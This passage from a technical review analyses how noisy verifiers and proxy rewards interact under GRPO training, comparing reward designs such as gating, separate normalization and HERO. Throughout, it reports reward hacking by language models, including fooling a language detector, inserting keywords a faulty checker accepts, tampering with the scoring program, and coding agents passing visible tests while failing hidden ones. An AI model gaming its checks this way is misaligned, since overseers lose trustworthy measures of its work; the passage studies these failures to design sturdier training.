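A fixed error rate can be fairly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a verifier that errs at random, and summarized it by

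$$J = \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. Since the reward is 1 or 0, correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. If p is the share of a model's answers to a prompt that are wrong, then in a simplified model of training it changes at the rate

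$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Whenever J is positive, wrong answers die out in the end, and noise only slows this down. When J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the formula predicts.

However, real runs end before the effect of the noise has disappeared. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, runs with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, one Qwen model reached 72.0% on a standard maths test, only about four points less than with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30%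 were reversed.

On Tao and colleagues' problems, J is 0.10, 0.37 and 0.68 for the three rule-based checkers and between 0.44 and 0.51 for the reward model, depending on the pass mark. If the errors were random, training on the reward model would work better than training on two of the three rule-based checkers. But a learned score's errors usually follow patterns that the model being trained can learn.

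A verifier's errors can also affect what a model learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and added specific faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Predictable false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at the start included nearly every correct answer. One model switched to Chinese, the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

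Predictable false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50, and learning stalled because nearly every answer earned the same reward. Other versions of the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

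Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the pattern. If three responses contain a word and their true advantages are +1, −1 and −1, the word's conditional advantage is −0.33. A model can put "Certainly" in front of sound reasoning, but responses with "python" tended to contain code the model couldn't run, followed by an invented output, so rewarding that word rewarded a bad method. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common patterns with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage died out on their own.

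The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would turn out. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker's tolerance so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with worse results, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

Natural gaps in tests can be much less dangerous than planted faults. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set with about a hundred extra tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed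 the larger set didn't grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes.

One plausible reason is that a model can exploit a gap in one task's tests only on that task, whereas "Certainly" worked on every task. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong, so the stricter tests were imperfect too. The result covers 400 steps and small models, and a stronger model might find weaknesses that apply to more tasks.

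Stronger models find ways to pass tests without meeting the specification. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 programs, from a file parser to an operating system kernel, while running visible tests of single features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it must be ordinary unfinished work. The agents were not being trained and only revised their programs against the visible tests, which makes it more worrying that the gap often persisted or widened as they kept revising.

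Training can take this to an extreme when the model can interfere with the program that scores it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

### A policy that passes and a policy that solves

Suppose policy H passes the verifier's checks on 95% of tasks but solves only 30% of the tasks, while policy G passes on 80% and solves all of those. A learned score that is higher for better work averages 0.1 for H and 0.9 for G.

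Strict priority selects H, because H scores 95% on the checks and G scores 80%. Adding the proxy score with a weight of 0.5 selects G instead, since H totals 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00 and G totals 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. G wins only if its lead of 0.8 on the proxy makes up for its deficit of 0.15 on the checks, which takes a weight above 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. With a cautious weight of 0.1, the sum also selects H.

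If the proxy scores are reversed, so that H gets 0.9 and G gets 0.1, both rules pick H, and the sum does so by a much wider margin, 1.40 to 0.85. If better tests then lower H's pass rate to 50%, strict priority correctly picks G. But a proxy weight large enough to correct a bad verifier can also overrule a good one. The sum gives H 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 and G 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85, so it still picks H, which solves 30% of the tasks.

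The comparison is less damaging to strict priority when it applies to single answers, as it usually does in language-model training. On a task that honest attempts can solve, honest and cheating answers both pass, and the proxy breaks the tie. A good proxy ranks the honest answer higher, so training moves away from H's behaviour. Cheating gets established on hard tasks that no honest attempt solves, because only the cheating answer passes, so it ranks first. A sum with a proxy weight below 1 doesn't prevent this either, because it also ranks every pass above every failure.

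### Judging the work instead of the result

Some writers would not give the outcome priority even if the verifier matched its reference perfectly. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for the research organization Ought (2022), placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimize a system for its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people understand and supervise the reasoning directly. In one of their examples, developers could train an AI business adviser on decisions that turned out to be profitable, or train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges good in advance.

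Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. The first is that it works on tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where developers can't get the outcomes to train on. Those tasks have no verified reward, so this reason doesn't help rank two signals. The second is that, in the long run, process supervision avoids catastrophes caused by systems that game their outcome measures. This reason applies directly, because H games its outcome measure.

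Ought also describes a compromise for the business adviser, in which the system finds several options that look about equally good in advance, then chooses between them by predicting their long-term results. This is lexicographic priority with some slack, but it puts the judgement of the process first and the outcome second.

Interest in supervising steps grew through work on maths. Uesato and co-authors compared process and outcome feedback on word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the broader safety idea from Paul Christiano through Holden Karnofsky, and says people have also called it MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", since 2025. The overseer considers a step's long-term effects before approving it, but training makes the system pursue only that approval.

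This argument is weaker when applied to a process reward model (PRM). Ought had in mind people who understand the steps, whereas a PRM only imitates their judgements, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. The human judgements can also be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are. Some PRMs don't supervise the process in Ought's sense. A progress reward like Setlur and colleagues' favours steps that raise the chance of passing the final check, so it rewards the first step of a cheat if cheating makes passing more likely.

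The argument supports careful human judgement over a faulty outcome measure. It supports a process reward model (PRM) only as far as the PRM reproduces that judgement while being used to train a model. Liu and colleagues found that PRMs often choose between finished answers better than outcome-level scores do, but that this advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can beat them.

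### Repairing the check

Defenders of strict priority can accept most of this evidence and conclude that developers should fix the verifier. Huang and colleagues improved a rule-based verifier by having a small language model recheck only the answers it rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

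But a more accurate verifier isn't always a safer one. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better, it improved on a fixed test set. In training, however, the policy began producing meaningless responses that the new verifier accepted after about 450 steps, and true accuracy fell. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much more robust, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from GPT-4o, which served as the standard.

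Occasional access to a trustworthy check also helps. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step and the faulty one at all others, and runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases, the model kept the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

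Slack is a weaker remedy. Strict priority would need a slack of 15 points before the proxy could rank G above H, and that much slack also allows a loss of up to 15 points of real accuracy whenever the verifier is right. A slack of one or two points can absorb random error, but a model that has learned to cheat can create a much larger gap.

A veto seems better suited to handling cheating. Designers can give a cheating detector priority over the verifier, so that any attempt it flags counts as a failure even if it passed. H gets 65 points of its pass rate from tasks it didn't solve. If the detector caught more than 23% of those passes and never flagged honest work, H would fall below G, and strict priority would correctly rank G higher. That catch rate is a modest requirement for a fixed policy, but training raises the requirement because the passes that the detector misses still earn full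 reward and so become more common.

Current detectors miss a lot of cheating. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model that compared ten attempts at once reached an F1 score of 0.63 (1 would be perfect) on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, and between 0 and 0.4 on cheating that showed only in the logic of the code. Lowering the advantage of attempts whose internal activity resembled cheating worked better in the experiment with the model that cheated 99.9% of the time. This cut its cheating rate to 24.9% and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Removing the opportunity to cheat is probably the best remedy where possible. One group that secured its scoring programs cut successful cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing honest success.

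### Error rates that would reverse the ranking

If the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and a share f + J of right answers from every policy, a policy with true accuracy a passes f + Ja of its checks. When J is positive, this pass rate rises with a, so using strict priority to compare whole policies picks the more accurate one, given enough test problems, even if the verifier is poor.

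A verifier can rank policies in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose policy G solves 80% of problems and the verifier judges all its answers correctly, while policy H solves 30% and never has a correct answer rejected. H scores higher than G once the verifier accepts more than about 71% of H's wrong answers. If H solved 75%, a false positive rate just above 20% would be enough. False negatives alone can also reverse the ranking. A policy that solves 80% of problems scores below one that solves 70% if the verifier rejects more than 12.5% of the first policy's correct answers, perhaps because of their format, and none of the second's.

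For single answers, the question is which signal to believe when the two disagree. Take one correct answer and one wrong one, and treat the proxy as a pass-or-fail check with some pass mark. Let t be the chance that a signal accepts the correct answer and f the chance that it accepts the wrong one. The signal ranks the pair correctly with probability t(1 − f), ranks it backwards with probability (1 − t)f, and otherwise leaves a tie. The odds that a ranking is right are therefore

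$$D = \frac{t(1-f)}{(1-t)f}$$

If the two signals' rankings conflict and their errors are independent, the signal with the higher D is more likely to be right. Tao and colleagues' reward model has a D of at most 12.8 when the pass mark is 1. The next table gives the false positive rate at which each rule-based checker's D would fall to 12.8.

| Rule-based checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rate at which the reward model should prevail |
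|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| With more format conversions | 38.6% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Best | 68.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |

So strict priority passes this test for all three checkers, even the one that misses 90% of correct answers. That checker leaves about 90% of such pairs tied, and the proxy can break those ties. The margin is thin, though, because that checker's 0.3% is a single wrong answer out of 364, and four would have reversed the ranking.

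The calculation leaves out pairs of wrong answers, where a cheating answer gains most on hard tasks. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the verifier's. This assumption favors the proxy if developers trained it on the verifier's verdicts, because the proxy may then repeat the verifier's mistakes.

Error rates measured on one set of answers don't carry over to another, either. Gupta and Joshi report that on other data the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That gives a D of about 76, twice the value for the two weaker rule-based checkers in Tao and colleagues' comparison. A developer would have to measure both signals on the same answers to decide which should prevail, and measure them again as training changes what the model writes.

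## Whether the priority survives the training algorithm

A developer who has measured both signals and decided that the verifier should take priority can choose rewards that rank every correct answer above every wrong one. This gives the verifier priority on single answers, but training can undo it in two ways. A policy is evaluated by its average reward over many prompts, and GRPO rescales each group's rewards before using them.

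### Correct answers on top, but the less accurate policy wins

A weighted sum can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still rank the less accurate policy higher, as in the earlier comparison of an 80% policy with a 79% one. Avoiding this may require a very small proxy weight. Suppose policy P1 answers 60% of problems correctly with a mean proxy score of 0.2, and policy P2 answers 58% correctly with a mean of 0.9. P1 ranks higher under strict priority over expected results. With a proxy weight of 0.5, P2 has the higher sum, 1.03 to 0.70. P1 has the higher sum only if the weight is below 0.02/0.7, or about 0.029.

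Adding the proxy reward only to correct answers does not help much. If P1 and P2 each have the same mean proxy score among correct answers as they do overall, the expected reward is 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66 for P1 and 0.58 × 1.45 = 0.84 for P2. P1 has the higher expected reward only if the proxy's weight is below about 0.05.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. Two Qwen3 models were trained on hard maths problems with a bonus for answers shorter than 200 tokens, given only when the answer was correct. A wrong answer scored 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, but it solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts instead of 63.4%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were 33% shorter, and it solved 45.3% instead of 48.1%.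 A designer might be happy with either result, but strict priority does not allow giving up correct answers for shorter ones.

Without a gate, the conflict can be much worse on hard problems. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and is always long, while a bare guess is always short and always wrong. If the reward is a weighted sum, with 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, honest attempts earn 0.09 on average and guesses earn 0.10. Guessing earns more whenever the chance of success is below 1/9. With the gate, a wrong guess earns nothing, so an honest attempt earns more on average whenever it has any chance of success.

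Li and colleagues proved a related result in a simplified setting with one hard reward and one easy one. If the two rewards have equal weight, the average GRPO update eventually leads the model to optimize the easy reward, whatever its starting point. With the gate, the average update leads it to optimize the hard one.

### A small weight that doesn't stay small

When answers tie on the main reward, cutting the proxy's weight changes nothing, as the example of padded solutions from Rahman and colleagues' experiment showed. The same happens when every answer fails the verifier. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are wrong, with proxy scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, whether the proxy weight is 0.05 or 5. (These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable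 Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does. Dividing by one less gives ±1.22.)

Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *AWM* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long documents, uses one millionth. That constant wouldn't make much difference unless the proxy weight were as small as a few millionths.

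If one of the two answers that scored 0.5 is correct, a weight of 0.05 gives it an advantage of +1.73, and the wrong answers that scored 0.9 and 0.1 get −0.53 and −0.62. The gap between those two wrong answers is 0.09, compared with 2.83 when every answer failed. The same weight therefore gives the proxy about thirty times as much influence when the verifier gives every answer the same result.

*AWM* shows that the difference between two answers' advantages is the difference between their rewards divided by the group's standard deviation. This normalization preserves the order of the rewards but not the size of the differences. The *AWM* reward relies on that order to keep every correct answer above every wrong one. However, an answer is encouraged only if its reward is above the group's mean.

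Li and colleagues also tested an ungated reward that put a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the bonus. It failed in three of their four maths runs. With the brevity bonus, the share of problems solved within four attempts ended at 20.2% for the smaller model and 21.3% for the larger one, far below correctness-only training. The other bonus rewarded a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. The smaller model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time and solving 4.0% of the problems, while the larger one did not collapse this way and solved 61.6%. When they varied the bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, a lower weight delayed the collapse but never prevented it.

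Li and colleagues blame the division by the standard deviation, which gives the bonus a large effect, whatever its weight, when every answer in a group is wrong. That must be part of the explanation, but on problems that a model solves less than one time in nine, a sum that weights correctness at 0.9 and the bonus at 0.1 can favour the bonus even without rescaling. Before training, the smaller model solved only 14% of held-out problems within four attempts, so both effects probably contributed. A run with a small bonus weight and no division would help to separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues tested GRPO without the division only with equal weights.

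### Correct answers that training discourages

Suppose three answers are correct, with proxy scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fourth is wrong, with a score of 0.5. With a proxy weight of 0.9, the rewards are 1.81, 1.81, 1.09 and 0.45, so each correct answer still outranks the wrong one. But the mean is 1.29, and the third correct answer falls below it. Its normalized advantage is −0.35, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

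Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, a paper on training models to write formal proofs, give the general result that when a reward has several parts, the parts other than correctness can give a correct answer a negative advantage. They say this happens if and only if the correct answers' average reward is below the group's average. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a correct answer gets a negative advantage whenever its own reward is below the group's average. In the example, this happens to one correct answer even though the correct answers average 1.57 and the group averages 1.29. The error matters because, if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, the correct answers' average can never be below the group's, and the stated condition would wrongly imply that no correct answer gets a negative advantage.

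A safe weight does exist for groups with mixed results. In the worst case, only one of G answers is wrong, one correct answer has a proxy score of 0, and all the others score 1. The unlucky correct answer earns 1, and the group's mean is (G − 1)(1 + w)/G. The mean doesn't exceed 1 as long as

$$w \le \frac{1}{G-1}$$

The weight can be at most 0.33 with four answers per group, 0.14 with eight and 0.03 with 32. The same limit keeps wrong answers from getting positive advantages in groups that also contain correct ones. When every answer in a group is correct, unless all the scores are equal, some fall below the mean and get negative advantages, whatever the weight.

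Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, saw the opposite error in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with a reward of 1 or 0.5 for a right judgement and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgement that earned −1 received an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of all the model's outputs were wrong and had positive advantages.

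### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Gupta and Joshi note that Dr. GRPO also removes an adjustment for answer length. Without the division, the weight matters again, but every advantage keeps the same sign.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately before applying the weights, much as *CORA* does, and then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. If every answer fails, the verifier contributes nothing and the proxy contributes in proportion to its weight.

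Yan and colleagues instead use only the verifier to set the sign of the advantage. They rescale the other scores within each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A correct answer with rescaled score s gets an advantage of s, and a wrong one gets −(1 − s).

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, rank answers by correctness, with ties broken first by length in coarse bands and then by a learned model's preference. An answer's reward is its verifier result plus a bonus of at most 0.1 that depends on its rank. They clip the advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most +0.001 for wrong ones.

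The table applies these rules to the last two examples, ignoring length and the rescaling across the batch.

| Rule | Best wrong answer when all four fail, proxy weight 0.05 | Same answer, proxy weight 5 | Low-scoring correct answer in the mixed group, proxy weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.35 |
| No division by the standard deviation | +0.02 | +2.00 | −0.20 |
| Separate normalization | +0.07 | +7.07 | −0.78 |
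| Sign set by the verifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexicographic ranks with clipping | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.50 |

The first two remedies restore the meaning of a small weight but don't protect the correct answer. Separate normalization discourages the correct answer more than GRPO does, because it stretches the proxy scores to a standard spread however close together they are. This can even rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose answers A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and the proxy gives C 0.51 and the others 0.50. With a proxy weight of 0.9, A's combined advantage is 0.48 and C's is 0.56, so a 0.01 difference in proxy score reverses their order. A plain sum with the same weight would put A far ahead. Separate normalization guarantees that correct answers rank above wrong ones only if the weight is below √(2/G) for G answers, or about 0.35 for 16.

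#### Results without the division, and with separate normalization

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared both remedies with GRPO on a task in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to call software tools. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3, and another scored the format as 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, separate normalization reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never produced the correct format.

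They see that failure as a sign of instability. Another possible reason is that the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation had been amplifying it whenever the answers tied on correctness. Without that division, the format reward may have been too small for the model to learn from.

In the maths experiments, the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a hard competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with separate normalization and 23.1% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8%, so the advantage over GRPO came mostly from avoiding a loss of accuracy. Two larger models lost accuracy on AIME under both methods, but lost less with separate normalization.

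Lowering the length reward's weight did little to restore the priority of correctness. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet one of the larger models (7 billion parameters) kept to the length limit about as strictly as it did with a weight of 1. It became clearly less strict only at a weight of 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under that condition, separate normalization scored 57.7% on AIME and GRPO scored 53.3%, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model.

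These results favour using the gate and separate normalization together. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that separate normalization alone isn't enough. They tested a similar method with equal weights and no gate, and the share of problems solved within four attempts ended between 2% and 22% in all four maths runs. Their bonuses were probably easier to exploit, since 200 tokens, unlike 4,000, leave very little room for real reasoning. Developers have adopted the method anyway, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

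#### Results of fixing the sign

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter theorem prover, using the proof checker Lean as the verifier and adding rewards for short, unrepetitive proofs. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Training | MiniF2F, share proved | PutnamBench, problems solved (of 644) | Mean proof length on PutnamBench, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, verifier only | 84.8% | 27 | 30,148 |
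| GRPO, plain sum | 83.2% | 24 | 26,216 |
| Sign set by the verifier | 85.3% | 31 | 28,510 |

So fixing the sign made proofs slightly shorter with no loss of correctness, whereas the plain sum made them shorter but somewhat less often correct. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign. A valid proof earned 1 and a failed one −1, while the two extra rewards could each range from −1 to 1 with the same weight. A short failed attempt could outscore a long valid proof, so the plain sum didn't give correctness priority even for single answers. The new rule also lets the model learn from groups in which every proof fails, which verifier-only GRPO can't do. In addition, each method used the mix of hard and easy problems that suited it best.

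Under the rule, if a correct answer has the lowest proxy score in its group and a wrong answer has the highest, both get an advantage of zero, even though these are the answers on which the signals disagree most. The rule also stops applying once the share of correct answers to a prompt passes a threshold. The formula that replaces it, as printed, normalizes only the extra rewards, so training can reinforce a wrong answer.

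Garg and colleagues changed the baseline to the group's mean or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher, so an answer that scores below the pass mark never gets a positive advantage. After training on code, the model judged code slightly less accurately than with GRPO (65.5% against 67.1%) and maths slightly more accurately (61.7% against 60.2%). Training on maths lowered accuracy on maths by 1.5 points and made almost no difference on code. When Niu and colleagues used a baseline that was always fixed, accuracy dropped and training became unstable, so keeping the group's mean for stronger groups is probably important.

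#### Results of ranking

Ranks alone don't preserve the priority. *GOPO* (2026), designed for tasks with no verifier, gives the best answer in a group an advantage of +2, the worst −2 and the rest evenly spaced values in between. Even with a lexicographic ranking, the third correct answer in the mixed group would get −0.67, because the ranks don't show where correct answers end and wrong ones begin.

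Niu and colleagues' method keeps that information through the verifier result and the clipping. For their groups of eight answers, the safe limit on the rank bonus is 0.14. Their bonus is at most 0.1, so the clipping matters only when every answer has the same verifier result. They found that larger bonuses lowered accuracy and that clipping made the drop smaller.

With a ranking that put correct answers first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 53.4% with GRPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9%, compared with 62.9%. Both also wrote shorter answers than with GRPO. When the ranking no longer put correct answers first, the smaller model's average on six benchmarks fell from 47.1% to 45.7%.

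The learned reward model's preferences seem to account for less than half of the gain. In a test on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the full method 38.0%. A version that ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered them randomly within each class reached 37.5%, about 70% of the improvement. A plausible reason is the clipping. When every answer fails, it removes nearly all the positive advantages and keeps the negative ones, so even a random order discourages wrong answers on balance. When every answer is correct, even a random order encourages correct answers on balance. The model being trained therefore learns from the verifier's result in groups that provide no signal under GRPO, even if the learned reward model's rankings are uninformative.

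Ranking's advantage over GRPO also disappeared in larger groups. With eight answers per prompt, ranking averaged 55.3% and GRPO 54.3%, but with 16, both averaged 55.4%. This fits Pu and colleagues' argument that sampling more attempts can provide much of the benefit of a dense reward.

### A "lexicographic" reward that reverses the order

The priority can also be lost before training begins, in the formula for the reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. A language model judges each proposal yes or no on five primary criteria (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four secondary ones (layout, writing, innovation and length). The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with primary criteria satisfied before secondary ones count, although none of the criteria is a verified outcome.

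If p is the number of primary criteria that a proposal meets and s the number of secondary ones, the printed formula is

$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p+s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The secondary criteria count only when the proposal fails at least two of the primary ones. A truly lexicographic reward would be 5p + s, since the secondary criteria can add at most 4.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | *EvoIdeator* reward | 5p + s |
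|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns a reward of 7, more than a proposal that meets all nine criteria. Revising it to meet a fourth primary criterion lowers the reward to 4. A proposal that meets only one primary criterion can earn as much as one that meets all nine.

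This is unlikely to be a misprint, because the accompanying text explains both cases in the same order as the formula. The reward counts only the primary criteria when a proposal meets nearly all of them, and otherwise uses the full sum to encourage early progress on the secondary ones. Swapping the two cases would bring the formula much closer to the stated aim, since a proposal that meets three primary criteria would then earn at most 3, and one that meets four would earn at least 4.

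The trained model still improved. After one round of feedback, its proposals met about 3.2 of the five primary criteria on average, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. First drafts met only about 1.5 after training and 1.1 before it, so most of them must have earned the plain sum of all nine criteria, with no priority at all. Revised proposals were close to the point where meeting another primary criterion lowers the reward. (These averages come from a different judge than the one used in training, so the model may have reached that point more or less often during training.)

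*EvoIdeator* presents the model's weaker results on innovation and length as an expected tradeoff of putting primary criteria first, but the formula gives little reason to expect one, because it gives full credit for secondary criteria on most drafts. Innovation in fact rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the revised proposals, while compliance with the length limits fell from 0.33 to 0.18. None of the paper's three research questions compares this reward with a plain sum or a properly lexicographic one, so the improvement isn't evidence for strict priority.

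## What the learned reward should do when the verifier cannot separate answers

When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, nearly every rule compared so far pushes the model towards the correct ones. The rules differ much more on tied groups, where every answer gets the same verifier result. GRPO alone produces no update from a tied group, and its rescaling lets any added learned score determine the whole update. So a designer who gives the verifier priority still has to decide whether the learned score should count in tied groups, and in which ones.

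### How often the verifier gives a tie

Pu and colleagues' formula for the chance of a usable signal also gives the chance of a tie among G attempts, each with success probability p:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With p = 0.05 and G = 8, about 66% of groups are tied, and in nearly all of these every answer fails. At p = 0.95 the share is the same, but the tied answers are all correct. At p = 0.5 it is below 1%. Ties are therefore most common on problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

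Using a larger model only slightly reduces the share of prompts that get no correct answer. Before training, Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer to 45.6% of the prompts in one maths collection and 82.9% in the other. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 41.7% and 79.2%. One pass of GRPO through the data lowered these shares by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

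Some of those failures may not be real. After GRPO, the larger model solved 61.7% of a standard set of MATH test problems with one attempt each. If it failed every attempt on 39.3% of similar training prompts, it would have to solve nearly all the others every time to reach a similar score. Harder training prompts could explain the mismatch, but so could a checker or length limit that rejected some good answers.

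Ties among correct answers matter more on easy tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which used exact, computed rewards, found that outcome-only rewards reached their maximum within a few steps and provided almost no training signal afterwards.

Leaving a tied group alone can still change the model, because a KL penalty pulls it towards its reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems on which 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. On these problems, the penalty dominated the updates.

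According to *RLVP* (2026), a dense signal is useful when it creates differences within a group that the outcome lacks, provided the model can reach the states where those differences appear. That explains why designers want a learned score in tied groups, but a difference between two answers helps only if the score favours the right one. The main designs use it in different places:

| Design | Mixed results | All answers wrong | All answers correct |
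|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | Verifier separates the classes, proxy ranks within each | Proxy ranks the answers | Proxy ranks the answers |
| VeriGate | Verifier only | PRM scores the steps | No reward signal |
| Correct-only gate (H2R, ETR) | Verifier comes first, second signal ranks correct answers | No reward signal | Second signal ranks the answers |

### HERO: ranking within both classes

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, splits each group into answers that passed the verifier and answers that failed. Within each class it finds the lowest and highest reward-model scores and places every score s on a scale from 0 to 1:

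$$u = \frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero.) The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer failed} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passed} \end{cases}$$

Since u lies between 0 and 1, failed answers score between −α and α, and passed answers between 1 − β and 1 + β. Every passed answer outranks every failed one if α < 1 − β, which is the same as

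$$\alpha + \beta < 1$$

The method allows α and β to be as high as 1, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that every passed answer scores above every failed one. With α = β = 0.6, the best failed answer would get 0.6 and the worst passed answer 0.4. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems that are easy to verify and 0.1 for the rest, which keeps passed answers well above failed ones.

When every answer fails, neither a narrow band nor a small weight limits the learned reward's influence. HERO's rescaling only shifts and scales the scores, and GRPO's normalization undoes both, so the answers get the same advantages as in training on the learned reward alone.

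HERO also gives more weight to prompts whose reward-model scores vary more, and the same cancellation could affect this weight. The printed formula multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by the weight, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would remove it. The weight can have an effect only if the code applies it after that division, as the method's name, advantage reweighting, suggests.

#### What HERO achieved

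Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 2,000 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem. In each cell below, the first number is the average over four benchmarks that a rule-based checker can grade, and the second is the average over two that needed GPT-4o to grade them.

| Training problems | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
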